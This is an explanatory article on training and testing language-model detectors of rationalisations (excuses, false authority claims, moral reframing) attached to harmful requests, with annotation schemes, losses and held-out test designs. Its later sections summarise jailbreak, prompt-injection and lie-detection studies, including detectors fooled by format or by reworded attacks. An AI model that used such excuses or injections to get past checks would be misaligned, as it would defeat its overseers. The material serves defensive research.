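# Do Language Models Trained to Detect Rationalisations Recognise New Kinds of Justification?

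## What is a rationalisation, and what would it mean to recognise a new kind?

A rationalisation is a reason that someone gives to make an act look acceptable, but that does not justify it. People rationalise to themselves, colleagues and courts, and now also to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and office assistants. A user who expects a refusal may attach an excuse to a harmful request, claim somebody's permission for it, or describe the harm as a good deed. Developers can respond with a detector, which is a model, or part of one, that judges whether a text contains a rationalisation. One way to make a detector is fine-tuning, which means taking a model already trained on a very large body of text and training it further on a smaller set of examples, in this case texts labelled "rationalisation" or "no rationalisation".

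A detector's training set contains a limited number of kinds of excuse, and people will come up with others. Much of the detector's value therefore depends on how it handles kinds that were not in that set. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests exactly this, so most of the evidence comes from related work on attacks, lies and ethical training.

### One request, with and without a reason

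Suppose a factory's monthly safety inspection was due on 1 March but took place on 20 March. An employee asks an AI assistant to fill in the form with the date 1 March. Anyone who later relies on the form will believe that the machines were inspected 19 days earlier than they were. If the employee gives no reason, the assistant can refuse this harmful request without having to recognise a bad argument.

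The employee might add "everyone does it", which is an excuse. Or the employee might falsely write "compliance approved it", referring to the department that checks whether the firm follows the rules. This is a false authority claim, an untrue statement that the speaker's role or someone's permission permits the request. "It saves jobs" is a moral reframing, because it describes a harmful act as serving a moral value. Each of these is a justification strategy, a kind of rationalisation that recurs across many requests. If a developer trains a detector on these three strategies and uses a fourth, "nobody reads these forms", only for testing, the fourth is a held-out strategy because it appears nowhere in training.

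A sound justification can look very similar. Another employee also asks to change 20 March to 1 March, but explains that the inspection did take place on 1 March and that a clerk typed the upload date by mistake. The employee attaches the signed paper log. The topic and most of the words are the same, but this reason, if true, makes the change right because the form will then be accurate.

The difference between the two employees does not depend on whether their claims are false. Everyone at the plant may backdate forms, a clean record may keep a contract and the jobs that go with it, and the forms may go unread, but the date would still be wrong. The authority claim is false by definition, though the text alone may not show it. In this example even real approval would not justify the date, because compliance cannot make an inspection have happened on a day when it didn't. If the employee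 had asked to open a restricted file instead, real approval might have justified the request, and a detector would have needed a fact from outside the message to tell whether the approval was real.

"It saves jobs" is hard to label for a different reason. Jobs matter, so anyone who labels this a rationalisation has judged that saving them does not outweigh a hidden risk to the people working at the machines. Some such labels will be moral judgements that thoughtful people would dispute.

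Philosophers often define rationalisation by the thinking that produced the reason instead. In *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2017) say it occurs when something like self-interest makes a person favour a conclusion and then biases the person's search for justifications. This is close to what psychologists call motivated reasoning, which is reasoning towards a conclusion already favoured. In *What is "Rationalization"?*, Schwitzgebel (2007) had earlier accepted the odd-sounding consequence that someone with a sound justification may still be rationalising. The employee with the mistyped date would be rationalising if a bonus depended on the early date and the employee looked for a clerical error to blame and happened to find a real one.

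A detector that reads a single message has little evidence of how the writer searched for reasons, so a definition of rationalisation based on the quality of the reason suits it better. That definition excludes biased thinking behind a good reason, and this omission matters more when the model is inspecting its own reasoning.

### Two older lists of strategies

In *Techniques of Neutralization*, Sykes and Matza (1957) explained juvenile delinquency by arguing that delinquents stretch the exceptions to ordinary norms. Criminal law recognises defences such as necessity and self-defence, and delinquents extend these further than the law or society at large will accept. A leading theory of the day held instead that delinquents live by an inverted moral code. Sykes and Matza objected that many delinquents feel guilt, admire honest people and keep rules about whom one may rob, which would be strange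 if they rejected ordinary morality. On their account, a rationalisation has the same form as a legitimate defence, which is one reason to expect that wording alone will be a poor way to tell them apart.

They named five techniques and gave each a slogan:

- Denial of responsibility ("I didn't mean it") puts the act down to accident or to outside forces such as bad companions.
- Denial of injury ("I didn't really hurt anybody") plays down the harm, so that stealing a car becomes "borrowing" it.
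- Denial of the victim ("They had it coming to them") turns the harm into deserved punishment. It also has a quieter form, in which the victim is absent, unknown or abstract and hardly comes to mind.
- Condemnation of the condemners ("Everybody's picking on me") moves attention to the hypocrisy or spite of the critics.
- Appeal to higher loyalties ("I didn't do it for myself") puts friends or the gang above the law.

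Sykes and Matza argued that these justifications often come before the act and help to make it possible. Someone who offers one while asking an assistant for help is also doing so before the act. Criminologists have applied the list well beyond street crime. In *Catching neutralizations*, Hoekstra, Huisman and van der Schee note that criminologists have considered the techniques particularly important for explaining white-collar crime, which includes backdating an inspection.

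People with ordinary moral standards normally hold back from cruelty because they would condemn themselves for it. In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, the psychologist Albert Bandura (1999) examined atrocities and identified four points at which this self-censure can fail. People can redescribe their conduct by giving it a moral purpose (moral justification), giving it a harmless name (euphemistic labelling) or comparing it with something worse (advantageous comparison). They can obscure their own part in it by displacing responsibility onto an authority or diffusing it across a group. They can ignore or distort its effects. They can also dehumanise the victims or blame them.

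Bandura could draw on experiments. In Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience, more people carried out injurious commands when the authority was legitimate and close by, and fewer did so as the victim's suffering became more evident. In an experiment by Bandura and two colleagues, supervisors who believed they were giving electric shocks chose stronger ones when the group shared responsibility, and when the recipients were described in dehumanising terms. These experiments are evidence of how a justification affects the person who holds it, but they don't show how to recognise one in a text.

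### Why "new" depends on the list

In *Are Moral Disengagement, Neutralization Techniques, and Self-Serving Cognitive Distortions the Same?*, Ribeaud and Eisner (2010) compared Sykes and Matza's list with Bandura's and judged them broadly congruent, with some mismatches. Sykes and Matza's denial of responsibility covers both displacement and diffusion of responsibility, which Bandura treats separately. Their appeal to higher loyalties is narrower than his moral justification. Bandura's list also includes advantageous comparison, which theirs lacks, but has no equivalent of condemnation of the condemners.

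*A Model of Neutralization Techniques* (Kaptein and van Helvoort, 2018) provides a later and much finer list. It sorts 1,251 different neutralisations from the literature into four categories, twelve techniques and sixty subtechniques. When nine academics and practitioners classified thirty of the examples, their answers matched the paper's 93% of the time for the technique and 85% for the subtechnique. People can apparently apply even the fine divisions with some consistency, though thirty examples is a small trial.

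The employee's four reasons fall on the three lists roughly as follows.

| The reason | Sykes and Matza | Bandura | Kaptein and van Helvoort (technique) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Everyone does it" | No exact match; nearest is denial of responsibility | Diffusion of responsibility | Appealing to another norm |
| "Compliance approved it" | Denial of responsibility | Displacement of responsibility | Appealing to another norm |
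| "It saves jobs" | Appeal to higher loyalties | Moral justification | Appealing to another norm |
| "Nobody reads these forms" | Denial of injury, or of the victim | Disregard or distortion of consequences | Denying the facts, or reducing norms to facts |

Some of these placements are debatable. "Everyone does it" could also be a comparison with other people's wrongdoing, which Kaptein and van Helvoort classify separately. But the table shows that whether a strategy counts as new depends on the classification. Suppose a developer trains a model on "everyone does it" and holds out "compliance approved it" for testing. The test strategy is new under Bandura's list, but under Sykes and Matza's it may be another case of a technique already in the training data. Kaptein and van Helvoort even put appeals to an authority and appeals to what others do in the same subtechnique. A good score on that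 test would therefore be much stronger evidence that the model recognises new kinds of rationalisation under Bandura's list than under the other two.

"Nobody reads these forms" is a safer choice, because every list places it outside the three training strategies. But this holds only if the training excuses contain nothing like "it's just a formality" or "no one gets hurt". Such lines could easily have been included, because "excuse" is a loose label.

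Lists drawn up for AI use different categories again. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) sorts jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules) into seven families, and claims of authority appear in two of them. *PRISON* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2025) uses a single label, moral disengagement, for any sentence in which a speaker who is in fact responsible shifts the blame, intending to reduce their accountability. Because the label isn't divided into strategies, researchers can't use it to hold one strategy out of training and test whether a model recognises it. "It saves jobs" might not qualify as moral disengagement under this definition, since it blames nobody.

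### The measures

Test examples are in-distribution when they are of the same kind as the training examples, and out-of-distribution when they differ in kind. An example can differ in its strategy, its topic, or both. "Nobody reads these forms" is a new strategy on a familiar topic. When a hospital clerk who is padding a bill says "everyone does it", only the topic is new.

A detector usually gives each example a score and flags those that pass a threshold. The miss rate is the share of positive examples (here, rationalisations) that the detector fails to flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative examples that it flags. If it flags 85 of 100 rationalised requests and 10 of 100 sound ones, its miss rate is 15% and its false-alarm rate is 10%.

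AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It doesn't require a threshold, which makes it useful for comparing detectors but can also make it misleading. Rationalisations that use a new strategy might all score lower than the old ones but still just above sound requests. AUROC would then remain high, even though a threshold chosen on the old strategies would miss nearly all the new rationalisations.

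Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. It describes the model that answers, whether or not a detector is involved. A model can reduce this rate to zero by refusing everything, including a request to correct the clerk's typing mistake. Refusing a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal.

Published figures do not always fit these measures. Wu and colleagues report that models playing a detective averaged 44% accuracy, but a sentence counted as correct only if the model named exactly the right combination from five criminal traits. Readers cannot calculate a miss rate for rationalisations from that figure, and the models are now old.

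### Two hypotheses about what the model learned

Fine-tuning might teach the model how a reason relates to an act. Its score would then depend on whether the reason addresses what is wrong with the act. Backdating the form, for example, is wrong because it misleads people about safety. The model might instead learn the wording and topics of the strategies in its training set, such as the words "everyone", "approved" and "jobs" and the kinds of message they appear in.

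Both hypotheses predict the same good score on familiar strategies. Their predictions differ for "nobody reads these forms", which a detector of the relation should flag and a detector of wording will probably miss. They also differ for an honest request that happens to use the familiar words, such as "compliance approved the corrected date, see the attached log", which only the detector of wording is likely to flag by mistake.

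Wording can also mislead in the related task of identifying moralisations, which are arguments that invoke a moral value to support a demand. For *The Moralization Corpus*, Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025) collected 11,503 German passages by searching for words that suggest morality. In one of their contrasting pairs, both passages mention child poverty, but only the first is a moralisation. In it, a writer attacks a mayor for ignoring child poverty and demands that politicians answer for their mistakes. The second is a neutral report that researchers gathered data on child poverty.

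Moralisations made up 18% of the passages in the training and development portions and 45% in the test portion, which experts re-read more carefully. Every passage was found by searching for moral words, so a detector that had learned only the vocabulary would flag them all and be wrong on 82% of the training and development passages and 55% of the test passages. A detector of rationalisations has to use more than vocabulary, and it also has to judge whether the argument is good, because some moralisations are good arguments.

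In several of the questionnaire studies that Ribeaud and Eisner review, young people who accept one of Bandura's mechanisms tend to accept the others too, and the correlation is strong enough that researchers treat moral disengagement as a single dimension. These studies measure which people agree with which statements, so the statements themselves may still have nothing in common that a model could pick up from text.

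The model might also learn something in between, such as how to recognise reasons that appeal to what other people do or permit. After training on "everyone does it", it would then recognise "compliance approved it" but not other kinds of reason. Or it might learn nothing about reasons and just flag backdating. It would then catch "nobody reads these forms" every time, but it would flag the request just as readily if the employee gave no reason.

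## How is a model fine-tuned to detect rationalisations?

The developer's choices before training largely determine which of these things a model learns. The developer has to collect requests, find people to annotate them, choose what the model must output, train it, and decide what the assistant will do with the output.

### Collecting requests

Most messages to an assistant contain no rationalisation, so the developer needs a way to find those that do. Researchers who study manipulation in conversation have had the same problem. For *MentalManip*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) searched 220,579 exchanges from film scripts for 175 phrases that websites attribute to manipulative people, such as "you are too sensitive", and trained a small classifier to find further candidates. Students annotated the resulting 4,876 dialogues, and 4,000 remained after a quality review. For *SELF-PERCEPT*,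 Khanna, Seth and colleagues (2025) built a set of 220 conversations from transcripts of the television show *Survivor*. They gave a language model the definition of one manipulation technique at a time and had it extract matching conversations.

Filters like these mostly find the kinds of rationalisation their makers already had in mind. A developer who searches office messages for "everyone does it" will get many examples of that excuse and hardly any of the kinds nobody thought to search for.

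### Three questions for annotators

To decide whether a message is a rationalisation, annotators can judge separately whether it offers a reason, whether anything they can see supports that reason, and whether the reason would justify the act if it were true.

| Request and reason | Offered? | Supported? | Would license the act if true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdate the form, no reason given | No | – | – |
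| Backdate the form: "everyone does it" | Yes | No | No |
| Backdate the form: "compliance approved it" | Yes | No | No |
| Open a restricted file: "compliance approved it" | Yes | No | Yes |
| Correct a clerk's typing mistake, signed log attached | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the answer to the last question is "no", the reason is a rationalisation, even if it is true. If the reason would justify the act and the evidence supports the reason, as with the signed log, the annotator can label the request legitimate.

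The restricted file case is harder to label because true and false claims of authority can use the same words, so the text alone isn't enough to label a claim "false".

A developer could instead look up the approvals and label these messages true or false, but the training set would then contain identical messages with opposite labels, a problem that also affects lie detectors. If half the claims were false, a model could do no better from the text than give each a 50% chance of being false. And if the developer invented the false claims and took the true ones from real office mail, the model could separate them by style and appear to have learned to recognise lies. Labelling the messages "unverified" avoids both problems.

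In most existing annotation schemes, annotators mark only whether a text offers a certain kind of reason. In *SemEval-2021 Task 6* (2021), a shared test for detectors of propaganda techniques, the label "Appeal to Authority" also covers cases where the person cited is not an authority. *Holistic Inter-Annotator Agreement and Corpus Coherence Estimation* (Stefanovitch and Piskorski, 2023) describes a project in which about 40 people marked 23 persuasion techniques in news articles. Under the guidelines, they were not to check facts or apply their own views of what counts as an authority or a value, though some did so anyway. Becker and colleagues likewise label moralisations without judging whether the argument is good. A developer could reuse such labels to train a model to notice reasons, but would need new labels to train it to judge whether those reasons are good.

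In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) give a definition closer to what a rationalisation detector needs. They call AI-generated persuasion rational if it provides relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulative if it exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to damage someone's decision-making. They concede that the two are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite proven health benefits and shame the client in the same conversation. Similarly, the employee with the signed log might add "and everyone does it anyway", a bad reason in a legitimate request. Annotators can handle such cases by labelling each reason separately and then the request as a whole.

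### How far annotators agree

Researchers usually report agreement with a statistic that corrects for chance. Cohen's kappa, for two annotators, and Fleiss' kappa, for more, have the form

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P$ is the observed rate of agreement and $P_e$ the rate expected by chance. If two annotators each flag half the messages, they will agree on 50% by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is 0.6. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure, and on both 1 means perfect agreement.

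| Study | What annotators decided | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | Is this passage a moralisation or a neutral use of moral words? | κ = 0.71 |
| Wang and colleagues | Does this dialogue contain manipulation? | κ = 0.60 |
| Khanna and colleagues | Which of 11 manipulation techniques does it contain, if any? | κ = 0.43 |
| Stefanovitch and Piskorski | Which of 23 persuasion techniques appear, and where? | α = 0.34 |

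Annotators agreed more on yes/no questions than on long lists of techniques, though the table isn't a strict ranking because the texts and statistics differ. The news figure measures agreement before the annotators met to settle their differences. The project's two curators, who were more experienced, reached 0.59.

Three of the news labels closely match the factory employee's reasons: appeal to popularity ("everyone does it"), appeal to authority ("compliance approved it") and appeal to values ("it saves jobs"). When two annotators had marked nearly the same stretch of text and at least one had used the label in question, they disagreed 23% of the time for popularity, 22% for authority and 19% for values.

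Khanna and colleagues use the label "Rationalization" for speakers who justify bad behaviour with excuses or seemingly logical explanations. The label is narrower than rationalisation as defined here, because a separate label covers passing off self-interest as a noble cause. In the 12 dialogues labelled "Rationalization", a median of only two out of five annotators had chosen that label, which could be enough because each dialogue received the label with the most votes. The annotators sometimes confused rationalisation with intimidation, and they hesitated when a speaker fitted the definition but sounded sincere. A detector's training set should include correctly labelled examples of sincere speakers, since people can sincerely believe a bad reason.

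Annotators who agree closely can still be wrong, because they can share a misunderstanding. Bassi, Dimitrov and colleagues (2025), in *Annotating the Annotators*, had an expert recheck labels for 22 persuasion techniques in internet memes. Agreement between individual annotators and the expert ranged from 0.13 to 0.38 across sessions, and rose to between 0.46 and 0.61 after the annotators discussed each meme with a third person. The annotators' agreement with each other was a poor guide to their agreement with the expert. Of the 2,001 errors left after discussion, 1,102 were techniques the annotators missed altogether, and the expert's weekly feedback reduced these omissions less than it reduced wrong labels.

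Inexperienced annotators also missed cases in the study by Becker and colleagues. Of the same 150 passages, student assistants labelled 23–24% as moralisations, the more experienced researchers 38%, and five language models 59%. A developer who replaced student annotators with a model to save money might therefore miss fewer cases but raise more false alarms, though newer models may do better.

Another option is to keep only the examples on which everyone agrees. Wang and colleagues made such a set from 2,915 of their 4,000 dialogues. The labels are cleaner, but the detector's training set then leaves out the cases that divide people, which could easily include "It saves jobs".

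### Four possible outputs

During fine-tuning, the model reads a request and assigns probabilities to possible outputs. The loss is large when the model assigns the labelled output a low probability, and training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss. The table gives four training targets for two requests.

| Target | Backdating, "everyone does it" | Clerk's typing mistake, log attached |
|---|---|---|
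| Yes/no label | Yes | No |
| Strategy name | Excuse | None |
| Explanation | "Other people's backdating does not make this date true. Readers would still think the machines were inspected on 1 March." | "The log shows that the inspection took place on 1 March, so the change makes the form accurate." |
| Request without the plea | "Enter 1 March for an inspection that took place on 20 March." | "Replace a mistyped date with 1 March, the day of the inspection." |

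For a yes/no label the usual loss is binary cross-entropy,

$$L = -\left[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to "yes", and $y$ is 1 if the label is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". With natural logarithms, a model that answers "yes" with probability 0.9 has a loss of 0.11 when the label is "yes" and 2.30 when it is "no". If half the unverifiable authority claims carry each label, the average loss on them cannot fall below 0.69 unless the model finds a shortcut or memorises individual examples.

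A model can learn to predict yes/no labels without learning why a reason fails. Any feature that separates the two labels will reduce the loss, including the word "everyone" or the topic of backdating. Developers can limit this by having annotators highlight their evidence. *Less Is Moral* (2026) describes a detector of moral language that is trained with binary cross-entropy on every token (a word or part of one) to predict which words people highlighted, and then gives those words more weight. The same method could make a rationalisation detector give more weight to "everyone does it". But judging that reason also requires considering the act, so annotators would have to highlight the false date as well.

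With strategy names, the model divides its probability among a closed list of $K$ options, and the loss is

$$L = -\log p_k, \qquad p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_K = 1$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of the correct name. Suppose the list is "excuse", "false authority claim", "moral reframing" and "none". For "nobody reads these forms", the probabilities must still add up to 1 across those four, so a new strategy has no output of its own. If the model calls it an excuse, the assistant at least gets a warning. If the model chooses "none", the request passes as legitimate.

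Giving each name a separate yes/no output doesn't solve this, because a new strategy may score low on all of them, just as an honest request does. Adding "other" helps only if the model learns more from the examples under that label than the particular strategies they contain. This target also lets the model ignore the act, since it can name an appeal to what everyone does without assessing whether that appeal justifies the act.

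Models are also worse at naming a technique than at detecting that one was used. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B, a small model from 2023, and it correctly judged whether a dialogue contained manipulation 77% of the time. When naming the techniques, it found 82% of those present, but about two thirds of the names it gave were wrong. The training and test sets contained the same techniques, so none were new to the model. Giarrusso and colleagues prompted GPT-5, without fine-tuning, to assess 91 successful jailbreaks. It flagged 66% as attempts but recognised only 22% of the families of technique. With a list of types, these figures rose to 78% and 26%.

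Rare strategies are also a difficulty. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) reports F1 scores for a classifier of the 23 news techniques. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a model finds most cases and raises few false alarms. The classifier averaged 42 with all cases pooled but 24 with every technique counted equally, which suggests it did worse on rare ones. According to *A Cross-Domain Study of the Use of Persuasion Techniques in Online Disinformation* (2024), appeals to authority make up 3% of the labelled instances in the training data for this task, and appeals to values 2%.

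For a written explanation, the model learns to predict the annotator's text one token at a time. If the explanation has $T$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$ and the request is $x$, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

An explanation can describe what is wrong with a reason that has no name, so training a model to write explanations doesn't depend on a fixed list of named strategies. But the loss weights all tokens equally. In a 30-token explanation, the "not" that determines the verdict has one thirtieth of the weight, and the model can reduce much of the loss by copying details from the request and writing fluent prose. If annotators give every "everyone does it" message the same explanation, the model can learn to recite it as a longer name for the strategy. Annotators can make this harder by tying each explanation to the particular act.

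A developer who has a model write the training explanations should have people check them. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) tested 13 language models on moral dilemmas and found that nearly all their answers used the language of the most mature stages of moral reasoning, whatever the model's size or the prompt. In some models, however, the stated justification did not match the action chosen. *MFTCXplain* (2025) found that models' justifications for judgements about hate speech often differed from those of expert annotators.

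The last target is the request with the plea removed. The loss is the same as for explanations, but the model predicts the restated request. This target also needs no list of strategies, since a model could remove "nobody reads these forms" in the same way as "everyone does it". The most similar published method is Intent-FT, which trains a model to state the intent behind a request before answering.

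A model trained this way might learn to delete whatever follows "because", whether or not the reason was good. If it did that when the clerk was correcting a mistyped inspection date, it would leave only "change 20 March to 1 March", which looks like falsification. The restatement has to keep facts that change what the act is, such as the true date of the inspection. If nothing supports such a fact, the restatement should present it as the employee's claim, because a dishonest employee could invent it.

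### Legitimate requests with the same kinds of reason

If every training message that contains "compliance approved it" has the label "rationalisation", a model can achieve a low loss by detecting the phrase alone. The training set therefore needs legitimate requests that come with the same kinds of reason. For example, one employee asks to open a restricted file and attaches the signed approval. Another wants dates written day first because everyone at the plant writes them that way. This is a good reason because a date format is useful only if people share it. A manager wants help with a grant application because the grant would save jobs. To separate these from the backdating requests, the model has to evaluate how the reason relates to the act.

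Harmless training examples made a large difference in experiments by Wang and colleagues. Without fine-tuning, Llama-2-13B flagged 176 of the 184 harmless dialogues in their test set, a false-alarm rate of 96%. Their published scores imply that fine-tuning on their data lowered this rate to about 38%, with a miss rate of 17%. The harmless dialogues in that training set had passed the same filters as the manipulative ones, so many contained suspicious phrases. Fine-tuning the same model on any of seven existing datasets about toxic speech or mental health left the false-alarm rate above 80%.

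A false-positive rate of 38% would still be far too high for an office assistant. If 100 in every 10,000 requests contained a rationalisation, a detector with these error rates would flag 83 of those 100, along with about 3,760 legitimate requests.

### From output to answer

The threshold for a yes/no detector should depend on the cost of each kind of error. Flagging a request is worthwhile when

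$$p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}$$

where $C_f$ is the cost of a false alarm and $C_m$ the cost of a miss. If a miss is nine times as costly, the developer should flag anything above 0.1. This assumes that $p$ is an accurate probability, which may not hold for a strategy absent from training. The browser assistant, which highlights persuasion techniques for readers, leaves the threshold to them and provides a slider to change it.

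A flag doesn't have to lead to a refusal. The assistant can look up the approval or ask for a copy when an employee requests the restricted file, and it can decline to enter a false inspection date but offer to record the late inspection accurately. Naming the strategy can help the assistant choose a response, but a wrong name can lead to a worse one. If the detector mistook "nobody reads these forms" for an authority claim, the assistant might ask for proof of approval, which is irrelevant to a false date.

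When the fine-tuning target is a restatement of the request, the developer can pass that restatement to the answering model instead of the original. The answering model then does not receive the plea, but it also cannot recover a relevant fact that the restatement left out.

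## How can a test show that a detector recognises a strategy it never saw?

Suppose a developer trains a detector on the justifications "everyone does it", "compliance approved it" and "it saves jobs", and the detector then flags most messages that use a held-out one, "nobody reads these forms". It may have learned how a reason relates to an act, or it may have picked up another feature that the training and test messages share. Most of the work in designing a good test goes into ruling out the second explanation.

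The held-out strategy is missing only from the fine-tuning data. The underlying language model was trained on a very large body of text, which almost certainly includes people using the excuse that nobody reads the forms. The test therefore measures how much training on some strategies improves detection of others. It can't show how a model would handle an excuse that appeared nowhere in its training data.

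### Three protocols

In a leave-one-out test, a developer with six strategies trains six detectors, each on five of the strategies, and tests each detector on the strategy left out of its training. This resembles what happens in practice, where the developer trains on every known strategy and then somebody thinks of another. The developer should publish the result for each strategy, because an average of 80% could mean 80% on all six, or near-perfect scores on five and complete failure on the sixth.

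The developer could instead train the detector on three of the six strategies and test it on the other three. This is a harder test, since the detector trains on fewer strategies, and a single training run covers three new ones. But the result may depend on which three the developer chooses for training, and there are 20 ways to choose them, so one split isn't enough.

The most demanding protocol is to train a detector on one strategy and test it on all of them. Repeating this for every strategy gives a transfer matrix like the one below, which uses invented numbers. Each number is the percentage of rationalisations that a detector flags at a threshold that gives 5% false alarms.

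| Trained on | Tested on "everyone does it" | "Compliance approved it" | "It saves jobs" | "Nobody reads these forms" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Everyone does it" | 95 | 80 | 30 | 35 |
| "Compliance approved it" | 78 | 94 | 28 | 30 |
| "It saves jobs" | 25 | 30 | 93 | 40 |
| "Nobody reads these forms" | 33 | 27 | 38 | 96 |

The diagonal shows how well each detector catches new examples of the strategy it was trained on, and the other cells show how well it catches strategies it never saw. In this made-up case, the detectors trained on "everyone does it" and "compliance approved it" each catch most examples of the other's strategy, perhaps because both strategies appeal to what other people do or permit.

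A detector trained on one strategy can score poorly on another even when the two share features, because nothing in its training favours the shared features over those specific to the first strategy. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports this pattern for lies. Detectors trained on one kind of lie sometimes failed on others, but a detector trained on every kind did well on all of them.

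### The generalisation gap

The generalisation gap is the detection rate on known strategies minus the detection rate on held-out ones, at the same threshold $t$:

$$G(t) = D_{\text{known}}(t) - D_{\text{held-out}}(t)$$

Here $D(t)$ is the share of rationalisations that score above the threshold, or one minus the miss rate. If a detector catches 95% of known strategies and 70% of held-out ones, the gap is 25 points. The developer should report both rates as well as the gap, because a detector that catches only 30% of each has no gap. Some researchers compare AUROC instead. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), for example, lie detectors averaged 0.99 on the type of lie in their training data and 0.67 on new types.

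Nobody has labelled examples of an excuse that hasn't been invented yet, so the developer has to set the detector's threshold using known strategies and then keep it fixed. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a model will read. Biswas set each threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in one clean dataset, then used the same threshold on several kinds of test data. Miss rates ranged from 1% to 97%.

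A gap can also arise because the held-out strategy is harder to recognise, even for a detector trained on it. To separate the two explanations, the developer can train a second detector with that strategy included and compare both on the same examples. If the second detector also catches only 70%, the strategy's novelty does not explain the gap.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, made a similar comparison with 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text. On one set of attempts to extract a password, a classifier reached 99.5% accuracy when its training data included other examples from the set, and 79.4% when it included none. On another set, the figures were 97.9% and 96.7%. The paired figures come from different samples of each set, so the differences are approximate. Training on examples from the same set apparently helped much more with the first set than with the second.

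### Near relatives left in training

Suppose the developer holds out only "compliance approved it". The training set still contains "everyone does it", and in the invented matrix, training on that strategy alone is enough to catch 80% of the held-out messages. If the developer removed both strategies from the training set, detection might fall to about 30%.

In Fomin's experiments, two of the datasets consisted of plainly harmful requests. The classifier caught 71.1% of these requests on average when one dataset was held out and the other stayed in training, but only 44.6% when both were held out. For jailbreaks, and for instructions hidden in emails or other documents, removing the whole category lowered accuracy by only about one point compared with removing a single dataset. Training on a similar dataset therefore inflates the score in some cases but not in others, and the developer can't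 know which without running both tests.

A developer can control for similarity between strategies by holding out a whole group of related ones from training. Published lists group the strategies differently, so the developer should repeat the test with groups from more than one list. It also helps to search the training set for any remaining examples of related strategies, such as "it's just a formality" when the test is on "nobody reads these forms".

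Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, searched the public training data of two prompt-injection detectors for word-for-word copies of benchmark inputs. One detector caught 95.1% of the attacks in one benchmark and 2.1% in another, both at a 1% false-alarm rate. Its training data contained 1,116 complete inputs from the first benchmark. Searching for exact copies is a reasonable way to find reused benchmark text, but it would not find a reworded excuse.

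Overlap between the training and test data didn't always help. The same detector's training data also contained 53 of the 62 attacks in a third collection, but only as short prompts. When Liu placed these attacks inside the longer records that an AI agent reads, the detector caught 52% of the ones it had seen and 56% of the ones it hadn't. Liu concludes that the form of the training inputs mattered more than whether they contained the same attack. Similarly, a detector trained on one-line chat messages might miss even a familiar excuse in the middle of a long email.

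### The same requests on both sides

If the training set contains "backdate the inspection form, everyone does it" and the test set contains "backdate the inspection form, nobody reads these forms", a detector can pass the test by flagging anything about backdating. The developer can prevent this by splitting the requests between the two sets before attaching reasons to them, so that every version of a request stays in the same set. Shire and Kim (2026) use this rule for prompt injection in *PIDS-Bench*, where they keep each source example in the same part of the data as all of its paraphrases and disguised versions.

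The developer should measure both rates in the generalisation gap on the same new requests. If "everyone does it" is tested on inspection forms and "nobody reads these forms" on hospital bills, the gap reflects the change of topic as well as the new strategy. The developer can avoid this by attaching each reason to every test request where it makes sense.

The test also needs harmful requests with no reason attached, because a detector that flags those has learned to recognise the act.

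### One generator's style

If a language model writes all the rationalisations but the legitimate requests come from real office mail, a detector can separate the two by style, even when the strategy is new.

The perfect transfer reported in *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) may have a similar explanation. Nyoma trained small classifiers, or probes, on a language model's internal activity to distinguish lies from honest answers. A probe trained on any one of three subjects (geography, science or history) separated lies from honest answers in the other two with an AUROC of 1.000. But every prompt that produced a lie used the same role-play wording, while the prompts for honest answers were short, direct questions. Nyoma acknowledges that the probes may have learned this difference, and suggests training on one way of eliciting lies and testing on another.

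*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) describes a test of a probe meant to tell whether a prompt came from an evaluation or from ordinary use. When the researchers rewrote ordinary prompts in a benchmark format, such as multiple choice, the probe classified 94.5% of them as evaluation, confirming that it used format as a shortcut. The researchers then trained another probe on pairs that separated format from context, and it classified the prompts correctly.

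A developer can apply the same remedy to rationalisations by having each generator write both the bad reasons and the sound ones. Testing on messages from a generator or people who contributed nothing to training is also worthwhile. As a check, the developer can train a classifier to identify the source of each message. Fomin's classifier did this with 96.6% accuracy, which was a warning sign because 11 of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless text, so a detector could label their messages correctly just by recognising the dataset. Fomin then tried seven standard methods for making a classifier less dependent on such clues, but none closed the gap. Balancing the data before training is probably easier than repairing the detector afterwards.

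### Negatives that contain no reasons

Like the training set, the test needs legitimate requests that come with reasons. Otherwise, a detector can pass by flagging every message that gives a reason. Some of these requests should use the held-out strategy soundly. For example, an employee might write, "nobody reads the printed copies of these forms, so can we stop printing them?" The claim is almost the same as in the backdating request, but here it is a good reason for what the employee wants to do. A detector that has learned how reasons relate to acts should flag only the backdating request.

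One of Shire and Kim's prompt-injection detectors had an F1 score above 0.98 on standard test data, but it flagged about a third of a set of harmless prompts on security-related topics from public collections. When they added harmless lookalikes to the training data, false alarms nearly disappeared on lookalikes they had written themselves, but most of the false alarms on the public prompts remained. A developer who writes the sound requests for both training and testing may therefore wrongly conclude that the false alarms have been fixed. The test should include sound requests from a source that supplied none of the training examples.

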